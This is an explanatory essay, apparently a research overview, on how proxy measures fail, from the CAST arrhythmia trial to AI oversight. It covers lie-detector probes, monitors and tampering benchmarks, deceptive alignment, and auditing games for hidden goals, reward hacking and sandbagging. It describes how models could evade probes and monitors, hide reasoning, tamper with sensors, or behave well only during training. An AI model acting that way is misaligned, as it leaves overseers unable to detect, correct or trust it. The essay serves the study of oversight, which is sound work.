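The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a surrogate can fail. Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so CAST tested whether suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that all 1,498 patients in the tests of encainide and flecainide had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable heart monitor. The researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so they already knew that the drugs improved the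 surrogate.

They stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. The totals in the last row come from Journal Watch, a digest of medical research.

| | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

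Patients on the drugs were more than twice as likely to die. The drugs suppressed irregular beats, yet most of the extra deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Having few irregular beats was a good sign in patients who had never taken the drugs, but it was no longer reassuring when a drug was the cause.

Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are correlated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

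A surrogate can also fail less dramatically, by predicting which patients will do well but not which treatments will help. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients who had drug treatment before surgery. The surrogate was whether the treatment eliminated all detectable cancer from the tissue. Patients whose cancer was eliminated in this way relapsed or died at 0.44 times the rate of the others. But across the trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death, so the surrogate was almost useless for predicting which treatments would help.

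Buyse and colleagues give three explanations for such a gap. The treatment might affect survival without going through the surrogate, for example because it is toxic. Another factor, such as how advanced the disease was, might affect both the surrogate and survival. And doctors might respond to the surrogate by treating patients more aggressively when their tumours don't disappear, and if this works, those patients' survival catches up with that of the others.

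Later treatments can weaken a good surrogate in the same way. In advanced bowel cancer, researchers used the time until the disease progressed as a surrogate for survival. Across 10 trials from when patients had few options after progression, a treatment's effect on this surrogate explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, after more treatments had become available, it explained 46%.

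### Prentice's criterion for AI training

For AI developers, the treatment is a new training method, the surrogate is a proxy such as a text monitor's score, and the outcome is whether the model deceives people. Suppose that under the old method, 40% of models get a high suspicion score, and that 20% of high scorers and 2% of low scorers are deceptive. Overall, 9.2% of models are deceptive. Under a new method, only 5% of models get a high score. If the criterion holds, the share of deceptive models falls to 2.9%.

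But perhaps the new method only teaches models to write more politely. Seven-eighths of the high scorers, deceptive or not, then become low scorers. The overall share of deceptive models is still 9.2%, but the share among low scorers rises from 2% to 8.6%. A low score is now much weaker evidence that a model isn't deceptive, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, suggested by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, for judging whether a surrogate might mislead. Developers could ask similar questions about a training method. Could it make models more deceptive in a way that the monitor's score doesn't reflect? Could some third factor explain why the score and deception were correlated in earlier models? Could the method lower the score in some models when a lower score would mean less deception only in others? The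 last problem would arise if the training made clumsy but honest models sound better and left deceptive ones unchanged.

### Primes and their impostors

An almost perfect correlation can also have exceptions that matter. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (a theoretical research group), explains this with a test for prime numbers.

To apply the Fermat test to a number *n*, we pick a random smaller number *a*, raise it to the power *n*, and divide the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes. For example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when we divide it by 7. Most other numbers fail for some choice of *a*. For instance, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when we divide it by 15, so 15 isn't prime.

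But a few numbers that aren't prime, called *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number *n* with no repeated prime factors passes for every *a* if *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. A prime always meets this condition because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

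Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who picks numbers at random from that range until one passes for every *a* will get a prime more than 99.9% of the time. But if they look for a three-digit number that passes and is also divisible by 3, the only one they can find is 561, which is a Carmichael number. Passing is almost perfectly correlated with being prime among random numbers, but the correlation fails in this search because no three-digit multiple of 3 is prime.

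ARC is worried about an AI system that searches for actions in the same way. Its developers have sensors, such as cameras, that normally show a good outcome only when there is one. The system predicts what the sensors will show after each possible action and picks one that leads to good readings. If achieving the outcome is harder than tampering with the sensors, the search will tend to find an action that tampers with them. The sensors then show a good outcome for a different reason than usual, just as 561 passes the test for a different reason than a prime does.

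In principle, a direct detector could look inside the system and check why it predicts good readings. This works for primes, where one of the better tests mathematicians have found checks the intermediate steps of the Fermat calculation. If *n* is prime, a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* only if the number itself leaves a remainder of 1 or *n* − 1. The calculation for 561 with *a* = 2 produces 67, which leaves neither remainder, but 67² = 4,489 leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 can't be prime.

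Nobody knows whether a similar check always exists. ARC points out that people knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they found an efficient test without such exceptions. In its post, ARC estimates a chance of about 20% that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no efficient check exists, better access to a model's internals won't help, because the system itself might not distinguish a good outcome from a faked one. ARC also considers using many redundant sensors to make tampering harder than the task, but it is very frightened by the idea of a world where the most capable systems would tamper if they could.

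### Tests of tampering detection

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying this worry experimentally. In each, several measurements usually agree with the true outcome but can all be wrong together.

In the simplest example, a short computer program starts with a diamond in a vault, and a "protector" and a "robber" then change the vault's contents. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". The robber might take the diamond while someone leaves an equally hard rock in its place and rewrites the other two checks. All three measurements would then indicate that the diamond is still in the vault.

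The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of the diamond itself. For 5,000 simple programs, the detector could rely on the measurements because tampering never occurred. For another 20,000 programs, the researchers gave it the measurements but hid whether the diamond was there. When all three measurements were positive in this second set, the diamond was missing in one case out of five.

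The other datasets used stories, text and code. In the stories, an AI system had to make a certain profit, and sometimes planned to forge bank records instead. In the code dataset, the measurements were test results. One program was supposed to add two numbers but doubled the first one. It passed because its tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

The most successful method overall used cases where some measurements were positive and others negative, probably because tampering had fooled only some of them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these cases from the trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that had fooled every measurement. It beat simpler methods on three datasets but was far from perfect on the stories. On the code, the simple methods did better than the probes, but no method worked well.

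On the stories, a probe trained on the hidden answers was almost perfect, so the model's activations contained the information needed to tell real successes from faked ones. No method came close without those answers. Some detectors trained only on trusted stories even ranked faked successes above real ones, because a feature that correlated with success in those simple stories correlated with tampering in the others.

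Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so the experiments involved no deception by a model. They used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the datasets are artificial. Other researchers made little use of the benchmarks at first. One reason to doubt the approach is that it needs several robust measurements of the outcome, which may not exist for the tasks people most want AI systems to do.

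### Selection and Goodhart's law

Choosing the models with the best proxy scores creates a problem even if nobody tampers with anything. If we measure both quantities in standard deviations from their averages and again assume a straight-line relation, the expected target is

expected target = r × proxy score.

If the proxy and the target have a correlation of 0.6, a model that scores 3 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy is expected to be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on the target. Its high proxy score is probably partly luck. If both quantities are normally distributed, about 7% of models with that proxy score are at least 3 standard deviations above the mean on the target.

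Selection also makes the proxy less useful for choosing among the remaining models. Within the top 1% by proxy score, the correlation with the target drops from 0.6 to about 0.23, because these models' scores are so similar that other factors account for most of the differences in the target. The highest-scoring model is still the best guess, but a less reliable one than the original correlation suggests.

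Measuring a property through something correlated with it assumes that the two are related in the same way at every score, but often they aren't. Suppose an overseer has 100,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are deceptive and 100 are harmless stories with villains in them. A text monitor's scores average 0 for ordinary transcripts, 2 for deceptive ones and 6 for the stories, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

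| Transcripts scoring above | Deceptive | Ordinary | Stories | Share that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2,250 | 100 | 18% |
| 3 | 159 | 134 | 100 | 40% |
| 4 | 23 | 3 | 98 | 18% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 84 | 2% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 makes the monitor more precise, but raising it to 5 has the opposite effect, because nearly all the transcripts that score above 5 are stories. These stories are too rare to affect the correlation much across all the transcripts.

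These are both examples of *Goodhart's law*, usually summarised as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The drop from 3 to 1.8 is the *regressional* kind, which affects any imperfect proxy. The villain stories are *extremal*, because very high scores come from a different kind of case. CAST is *causal*, because the drugs changed the proxy without producing the benefit that normally went with it. In the *adversarial* kind, someone with different aims exploits the measure, such as a student who learns what the examiner looks for.

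Direct detectors are less vulnerable to the causal kind of breakdown. If a detector's reading depends only on whether a model is lying, the reading can improve only if the model stops lying. But real detectors also respond to other things, so selection or training can improve the reading without making the model lie less.

### Training with a lie detector

In *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI tested what happens to a direct detector under this pressure. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which answer is better. If people can't spot a plausible lie, this training can reward lying. A lie detector could warn the people judging the answers, but the model might then learn to fool it.

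The researchers created 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted facts given earlier. They trained lie detectors on 5% of the pairs, mostly using probes on a model's activations. They also simulated human reviewers, who preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time, but preferred the truth to a flagged lie 88% of the time. They then trained models on these preferences and measured how often the models lied.

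If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the reviewers prefer a random lie to the truth with probability

0.73 × (1 − t) + 0.12 × t.

Once the detector catches 38% of lies, a model that lied at random would win less than half the time, which is worse than an honest model would do. But a model that could find the lies the detector misses would still win 73% of the time, so a detector has to be much better than this to make honesty the easiest thing to learn.

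The results fit this reasoning. When the detector caught over 80% of lies, the trained models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers, and in the best cases only about 5%. A strong penalty for moving too far from the original, honest model (*KL regularisation*) also reduced lying, to around 25% even with a detector that caught only about 68% of lies. Models that learned from existing answers, with a method called direct preference optimisation, lied about half as often on average as models that tried out their own, probably because they had less chance to discover what the detector missed.

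With less sensitive detectors or weaker penalties, models could learn to lie in ways the detector missed. *Avoiding AI Deception* therefore recommends training on existing answers, with a substantial penalty and a detector that catches more than 90% of lies.

FAR.AI repeated the experiment on larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent answers flagged by a lie detector to a more reliable reviewer and the rest to a cheap one. When the detector caught 99% of the lies in the training data, 34% of answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were undetected lies, compared with 14% from the 405-billion-parameter version. The researchers found this trend encouraging, since better models might have been better at exploiting the reviewers' mistakes.

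However, if the detector still caught 99% of the trained model's lies, undetected lies could make up at most 1% of its answers, even if every answer were a lie. They made up 14%, so the detector must have caught a smaller share of the new lies than of the original ones. The detector was a probe that read the model's activations, so measuring closer to the target did not guarantee that the measurement would stay valid.

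A model can get past a probe by telling different lies or by changing how its activations represent a lie. The second is more worrying because it could also defeat other probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to make this change less likely by using the probe only to label the training data, so the model never received direct feedback on its activations. They also penalized the model for moving away from the original model, for the same reason.

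False alarms also rose when a detector's training data came from a different source, as detectors often do worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. When set to catch 90% of lies, the detector trained on matching data wrongly flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers, while detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For every 100,000 honest answers, that means 300 unnecessary reviews with the matching detector and up to 14,000 with the others.

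These experiments also don't show that a probe is the best detector to train with. Every lie contradicted something in the conversation, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect a text monitor to spot such lies easily and outperform the probe.

### Keeping one measure out of training

A developer who has trained a model to satisfy a detector can't learn much from the same detector afterwards, because an honest model and one that learned to evade it will both pass. A measure that had no influence on training can still tell them apart.

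Suppose one in five training runs produces an honest model, and a test passes 95% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones. The table compares several ways to use the test.

| How the developer uses the test | Share of passing models that are honest |
|---|---|
| Only at the end, rejecting models that fail | 70% |
| In training, which only teaches dishonest models to pass | 20% |
| In training, which makes half the dishonest models honest and teaches the rest to pass | 60% |
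| As in the previous row, with a second, equally accurate test at the end | 93% |

Training with the test can therefore be worthwhile, but the developer needs the second test to find out whether it worked. The 93% also depends on the two tests having different weaknesses. If 60% of the dishonest models that learned to pass the first test also pass the second, the figure drops back to 70%.

A second probe might well miss the same lies as the first. Some alignment researchers suggest training only against a fixed probe, then fitting a new one for the final check. If developers keep refitting the probe during training, training pushes the model to evade each new version, which might leave nothing for the final probe to find.

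A held-out measure also becomes less reliable if a developer adjusts the training after each failure until a model passes, because the measure then influences the training. If the developer instead rejects each failing model and starts again from scratch, a pass on the tenth attempt is as informative as a pass on the first.

Other researchers are more willing to use several strong and varied detectors in training. They hope that genuine honesty would be the easiest way to satisfy all of them, and some would accept fewer or less independent final checks in exchange. But without an independent check, nobody could tell whether the training had produced genuine honesty.

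Many researchers think the chain of thought is the best measure to keep out of training. It correlates with the model's reasoning but may not reflect it faithfully. The correlation has been useful because current models need to write out a lot of their reasoning for difficult tasks. But if developers penalise suspicious thoughts, a model might learn to stop writing them down while behaving as before. Penalising the chain of thought for ordinary product reasons, such as tone, might have a similar effect.

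This correlation already appears to be weakening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that there was no sign of hidden messages in its reasoning. Gizmodo noted that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

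The correlation could also break without any training against it. Astra uses a *looped* architecture, which passes information through the same layers several times so the model can do more work before it writes each word. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

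## Hidden goals: whether to look for planning, for the goal or for the denial

An overseer who suspects that a model has a hidden goal must first decide what to measure. She could look for planning inside the model, since a model that makes no plans may be less dangerous. She could also look for the goal itself, or ask the model about the goal and test whether its denial is a lie. Planning, hidden goals and lying can each occur without the others, so even a perfect detector of planning or lying could be a poor detector of hidden goals.

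### Models that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) prompted much of the interest in planning. It calls a system an *optimizer* if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. This definition concerns how the system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer searched for a way to do that.

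Training a neural network is also a search, because the training algorithm keeps adjusting the network's parameters to improve its score. If the finished network searches too, there are two objectives. The *base objective* is the one that training uses to score the network, and the *mesa-objective* is the one the network uses in its own search. In simplified form,

chosen model = the one whose behaviour scores best on the base objective

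its behaviour = whatever scores best on its mesa-objective.

Training selects only for behaviour, so any mesa-objective that produces the right behaviour during training is sufficient. Suppose a robot learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with blue doors and some other red object.

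In the worst case, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*, the model pursues the base objective only to stop training from changing its own objective. Their toy example is a robot that moves around a small grid five times. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two runs are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, the developers will permanently correct it. It would then reach B only once, whereas if it goes to A twice first, it can reach B three times. A robot that waits in this way behaves during training exactly like one with the intended goal.

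If the danger comes from a model searching for ways to achieve the wrong objective, internal search is a warning sign. An overseer might be able to detect this search without knowing the objective.

### Harmless planners and dangerous habits

Many harmless systems search, including route planners and chess programs. Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect search in models that have to cope with varied situations. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration. The model faces N kinds of situation, and each requires a different behaviour. If the model doesn't search, training has to divide its effort among them, so each gets P/N bits. If the model contributes x bits of its own search in every situation, and building that ability uses up f(x) bits of training, each situation gets

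(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For example, let P be 1,000 bits, and suppose that the ability to search is worth 20 bits but uses up 300. With 10 kinds of situation, the model does slightly worse if it searches (90 bits compared with 100). With 100 kinds, it does much better (27 compared with 10). Hubinger and colleagues admit that this calculation makes many questionable assumptions. But if it is roughly right, developers who train a model on very varied tasks will tend to get one that searches, and a planning detector would mostly identify capable models, whether or not their goals are acceptable.

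A system can also pursue the wrong end without any internal search. Imagine a program that learns to land a spacecraft on a pad that is always red during training. It follows fixed rules, steering toward red ground to one side and descending when red ground is underneath. It doesn't compare plans or store an objective, so a tool for reading its objective wouldn't find one. On a moon with a blue pad and a red crater, it would land skilfully in the crater. Alignment researchers call this *malign generalisation*, because the system remains competent in new circumstances but pursues the wrong end.

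A system like this can be complex, since its fixed rules could call on subroutines that plan routes or prove theorems. An overseer who examined the route planner would find an ordinary search for the shortest route, because the mistake is in the rule that sets the destination.

Researchers who emphasise search reply that a set of fixed rules amounts to an objective with several cases, which a good tool could still read. They also doubt that a system without search could be capable enough to do serious harm in unfamiliar situations. One analogy imagines two prisoners, each behind five locked doors that the guards each leave open one day in ten. If the guards' mistakes are independent, all five doors are open on only one day in 100,000. A prisoner who would leave only if he happened to find them all open will probably never escape, but one who plans his escape for an hour a day might get all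 five open at once, even if he spends the rest of his time like everyone else. On this view, the overseer should ask whether any part of a model's behaviour comes from a search for the wrong thing, even if most of it does not.

This reply is fairly convincing for the most dangerous models, since fixed rules are unlikely to cover obstacles that nobody anticipated. But it shows at most that search is necessary for serious harm, so it doesn't help to separate harmless planners from dangerous ones. Hubinger and colleagues left open whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a model to pursue a coherent but unsafe objective.

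### Detecting the planning or the goal

Suppose an overseer is responsible for 100 models. Of these, 40 plan internally and 10 have a hidden goal. Eight of the models with a hidden goal are also planners. Her planning detector is perfect, and her goal detector flags 70% of models with a hidden goal and 5% of the others. The last two rows of the table depend on the assumption that these rates are the same for planners and non-planners.

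| Models she investigates | Number | Hidden goals found | Share with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that plan | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Those the goal detector flags | 11.5 | 7 | 61% |
| Those that both detectors flag | 7.2 | 5.6 | 78% |
| Those that either detector flags | 44.3 | 9.4 | 21% |

The planning detector is perfectly accurate about planning, but its correlation with hidden goals is only 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the goal detector. Switching from the goal detector to the planning detector requires 28.5 more investigations to find one more hidden goal. If the overseer can do that many, she would do better to investigate every model that either detector flags. This finds 2.4 more hidden goals than the goal detector alone, with about 14 extra investigations for each.

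The planning detector is more useful if hidden goals are dangerous only in models that plan. It then clears 60 models without missing a dangerous one, whereas the goal detector misses 2.4 of the 8 dangerous models. As with tests for the capabilities that deception requires, the planning detector becomes less useful as planning becomes more common. If 90 of the 100 models planned, it could clear only 10.

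Assuming a perfect planning detector is also generous. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, and that researchers' limited understanding of neural networks would make it hard to tell whether a given model was one. The goal detector's error rates are also hypothetical.

### Catching deception while it forms

Once a model is actively deceiving its developers, it may also be able to fool their tools. A tool that summarises a model's internals has to leave most of them out, and a model that understood the tool could hide the important part in what the summary omits. For example, if an image classifier were set up to misbehave only at night, a summary might omit its check for dim light as a minor detail, even though that check triggers the misbehaviour.

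A more hopeful view is that the tools only need to warn developers while deception is forming, before the model can hide it. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment, and developers could look for each of them. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next training update, understand at least roughly what training is selecting for, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. If a model met only the first condition, developers could change the training before the model had a reason to deceive them.

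In *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (2022), Hubinger suggests experiments on precursors of deception. Researchers could test when a model trained to be helpful begins to avoid being shut down, or when it gives a problematic answer now so that it can help more later. He doubts that developers could train deception away once it existed, because the model might get better at hiding it. But evidence of precursors could help them choose training that is less likely to produce deception.

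Early signs of deception are correlates of it, so the chance to catch deception early is an argument for using a proxy. The argument holds only if deception develops gradually and developers check for it throughout training. Suppose a test detects a developing sign half the time. Over five checks with independent errors, it would detect the sign at least once in 97% of cases. But if it also wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models at each check, it would flag 23% of them at least once.

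Signs of a longer-term objective are ambiguous too, because developers may want a model to have one. A model that can manage a long project needs to care about what happens later. If developers penalise all such signs, they might just teach the model to stop showing them, as could happen with penalties for suspicious reasoning. Hubinger also warns that monitoring for deceptive alignment could make developers wrongly believe they have dealt with it.

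### Auditing games

A detector for a particular goal is useful only if someone has thought of that goal. The overseer often has to work out what the goal might be. Researchers test how well people can do this with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden property and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to have a hidden objective of *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how training assigns them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams discovered the objective. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers gave an AI agent tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and interpreting the model's internals. The agent solved the same game only 13% of the time, partly because it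 got stuck on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Because the agent had all these tools at once, the figures don't show how much interpreting the model's internals helped.

Sheshadri and colleagues designed *AuditBench* to compare tools separately. Their agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one other tool. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

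With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58% without using the model's internals. They had a second model write a wide variety of prompts, and the agent read the replies. One of these tools got the model to write the *user's* next message. With this tool, models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the tools that used internals helped.

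There were five of those tools. Three translated activations into words or labelled features, and two *steered* the model by changing its activations to push it towards honesty or confession. On average, their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Training in the behaviour | Training against confessing | Success with tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional documents | Imitating edited replies | 46.9%, up from 40.2% with chat alone |
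| Example conversations | Imitating edited replies | About 34%, roughly the same as with chat alone |
| Fictional documents | Also penalising confessions | 3.5 percentage points lower than with chat alone |
| Example conversations | Also penalising confessions | 3.8 percentage points lower than with chat alone |

Some successes don't show up in the averages. With chat alone, the agent found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. A tool that identifies features in the activations raised this to 8, because it found features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. A tool that describes activations in ordinary language raised it to 14. But two of the tools that wrote varied prompts did slightly better, with 15.

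Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and how much it helps the agent the *tool-to-agent gap*, and suggest three reasons for it. First, agents may not use a good tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a tool for continuing raw text, the agent never used it. Second, tools can distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these confessions. Third, the agent may see relevant evidence without working out what it means. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed specific tests. A tool found features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

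These results count against the idea that access to internals automatically makes an audit better, but they are weaker evidence about whether activations reveal hidden goals. Many of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary replies, so the text already contains plenty of evidence of them. The three tools that translated activations also used only 50 general prompts per model. A model that behaves unusually only with Anthropic researchers might have shown nothing relevant on those prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their main results come from a single base model, and that the gap might narrow as agents improve.

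Later work has also found mixed results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of clinical models with planted biases. All three tools that used the models' internals helped the auditor find biases about race, but steering made the auditor worse at finding biases about age. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success with implanted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

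Examining models' internals worked better in an auditing game about sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The team classified only one model correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. Because it relied on the models' text, it flagged all three harmless models and missed one that was sandbagging. Probes correctly indicated deception in the other sandbagging model, but they also gave false alarms on harmless quirks the opposing team had added, such as double negatives.

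### Testing the denial

If the overseer suspects a particular goal, she can ask the model about it and use a lie detector on the answer. Probes have done well on such denials, but lying is only a proxy for having a hidden goal. If a model has the goal but doesn't believe it does, its denial is honest and the detector can't flag it.

Some models with the wrong goal might have no such belief. The spacecraft program has no beliefs about itself. Even a deceptively aligned model doesn't have to be thinking about its deception. Hubinger's *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* compares it to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for one. It could follow its overseers' wishes because that generally serves its aims, then act differently when an opportunity arose. If someone had asked it earlier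 whether it was planning a takeover, it could truthfully have said no.

Test models can have the same limitation. Taylor and colleagues trained theirs directly to underperform, and warn that the models may therefore lack a robust concept of themselves as sandbagging. The *AuditBench* models are more promising for testing lie detectors, because their early confessions suggest that many knew about their behaviours. But the training against confessing might have taught some to deny a behaviour automatically.

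Suppose again that 10 of 100 models have a hidden goal, but only 6 of those 10 believe they do. The overseer asks all 100 about the right goal, and they all deny having it. If the lie detector flags 94% of lies and 3% of honest denials, it finds about 5.8 of the hidden goals and raises 2.7 false alarms. Even a lie detector that made no mistakes would find only 6. The goal detector from the earlier example found 7, although it was much less accurate at its own task.

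The lie detector is a better choice if the models that matter most are aware of their goals, which may be true of those that pursue complicated plans. In the example, if the overseer only needs to find the 6 models that know their own goals, the lie detector finds 5.6 of them and the goal detector finds 4.2, assuming awareness doesn't affect how well the goal detector works.

An audit can supply questions for the overseer to use with a lie detector. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the right one, and their agent produces ten guesses per run. The overseer could ask the model about each guess and run the detector on all ten denials. However, if errors on different questions were independent, a detector with a 3% false-positive rate would flag at least one honest denial in 26% of harmless models, so she would need further evidence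 before concluding that a flagged denial revealed a hidden goal.

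## Whether lie detectors read the lie or something that goes with it

Asking a model about a suspected goal and running a lie detector on its denial works only if the detector responds to the lie itself. Several groups tested this in 2026, and most of the detectors they examined responded at least partly to something else, such as the instructions the model had received, the style of its reply, or which model had written it.

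### What a probe learns from its examples

Many probes follow a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 and that Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Researchers take a factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and present it twice as the model's own reply. The system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one case and a deceptive person in the other. The researchers record the activations on all but the last five tokens of the reply, so that the probe can't learn whether the statement ends up true. They then fit a logistic regression to predict which prompt the model received.

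The model hasn't told a lie in either version, since the researchers wrote the reply. They hope the deceptive prompt puts the model in a state that also occurs when it lies. But the prompt may have other effects, such as making the model play a villain, and the probe can use any of these effects to tell the two versions apart.

A simple kind of probe shows how this goes wrong. It takes the average activations on the deceptive examples, subtracts the average on the honest ones, and scores a new reply by how far its activations point in that direction. Suppose that lying shifts the activations by u, playing a villain shifts them by v, and the two shifts are at right angles. If every deceptive example includes both, the probe's direction is u + v, and

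score = (shift in the reply's activations) · (u + v).

A lie without any role-play then scores |u|², and an honest story about a villain scores |v|². If u has length 1 and v has length 2, the lie scores 1 and the story scores 4. The probe looks perfect on the training examples, because the deceptive ones score 5 and the honest ones score 0. If the researchers instead put equal amounts of role-play in both sets, v cancels out of the difference, so the direction is u and the honest story scores 0.

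### False alarms on honest replies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce this and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. The method as described averages the probe's scores over each reply and picks a threshold that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the replies and took their 99th percentile. With the threshold corrected, the true-positive rate on a dataset of role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error didn't affect how the probe ranked the replies, so its AUROC stays the same. But the original threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies.

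Even a correct threshold depends on which harmless replies researchers use to set it. Cooney and colleagues use replies to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of those replies may wrongly flag a different share of fiction or jokes.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested these cases. They took two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes, one trained on the paired statements and one on role-played scenarios, and ran them on replies in which the model was openly not trying to fool anyone. In one test, a game of "wrong answers only", the model described the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for flamenco-dancing vines. In another, it played an actor rehearsing a student's made-up excuse about his grandmother's surgery.

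Both probes falsely flagged between 87% and 100% of the sarcastic replies, the wrong answers and the recited lines. Their false-positive rates were below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a lie from a story, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of replies and the other probe flagged only 4%.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the probes are meant to detect. If the target is strategic deception, all of them are false alarms. If it is any statement the model believes to be false, a probe that flags sarcasm may be working correctly. This second reading also explains why the probes reacted more to recited lies than to translated ones, since translating a statement doesn't assert it. It explains the peasant example less well, because the model presumably knows that people can't see evil spirits,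 yet one probe flagged almost none of these claims.

Gupta and colleagues note that their results may not apply to other probes or models. But an overseer using these probes to look for deception would quickly notice the problem. A 1% false-positive rate produces 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless transcripts. If just 100 of those transcripts are sarcasm or rehearsed lines and the probe flags 90% of them, the total rises to 189.

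### Recognising the model instead of the lie

Researchers often collect lies from one model and honest answers from another, so a lie detector can learn to tell the models apart instead of detecting lies. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues looked for sandbagging with probes that read *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a piece of text). The probes caught 89% of the sandbagging when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2% (95% confidence interval 0 to 8%) when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

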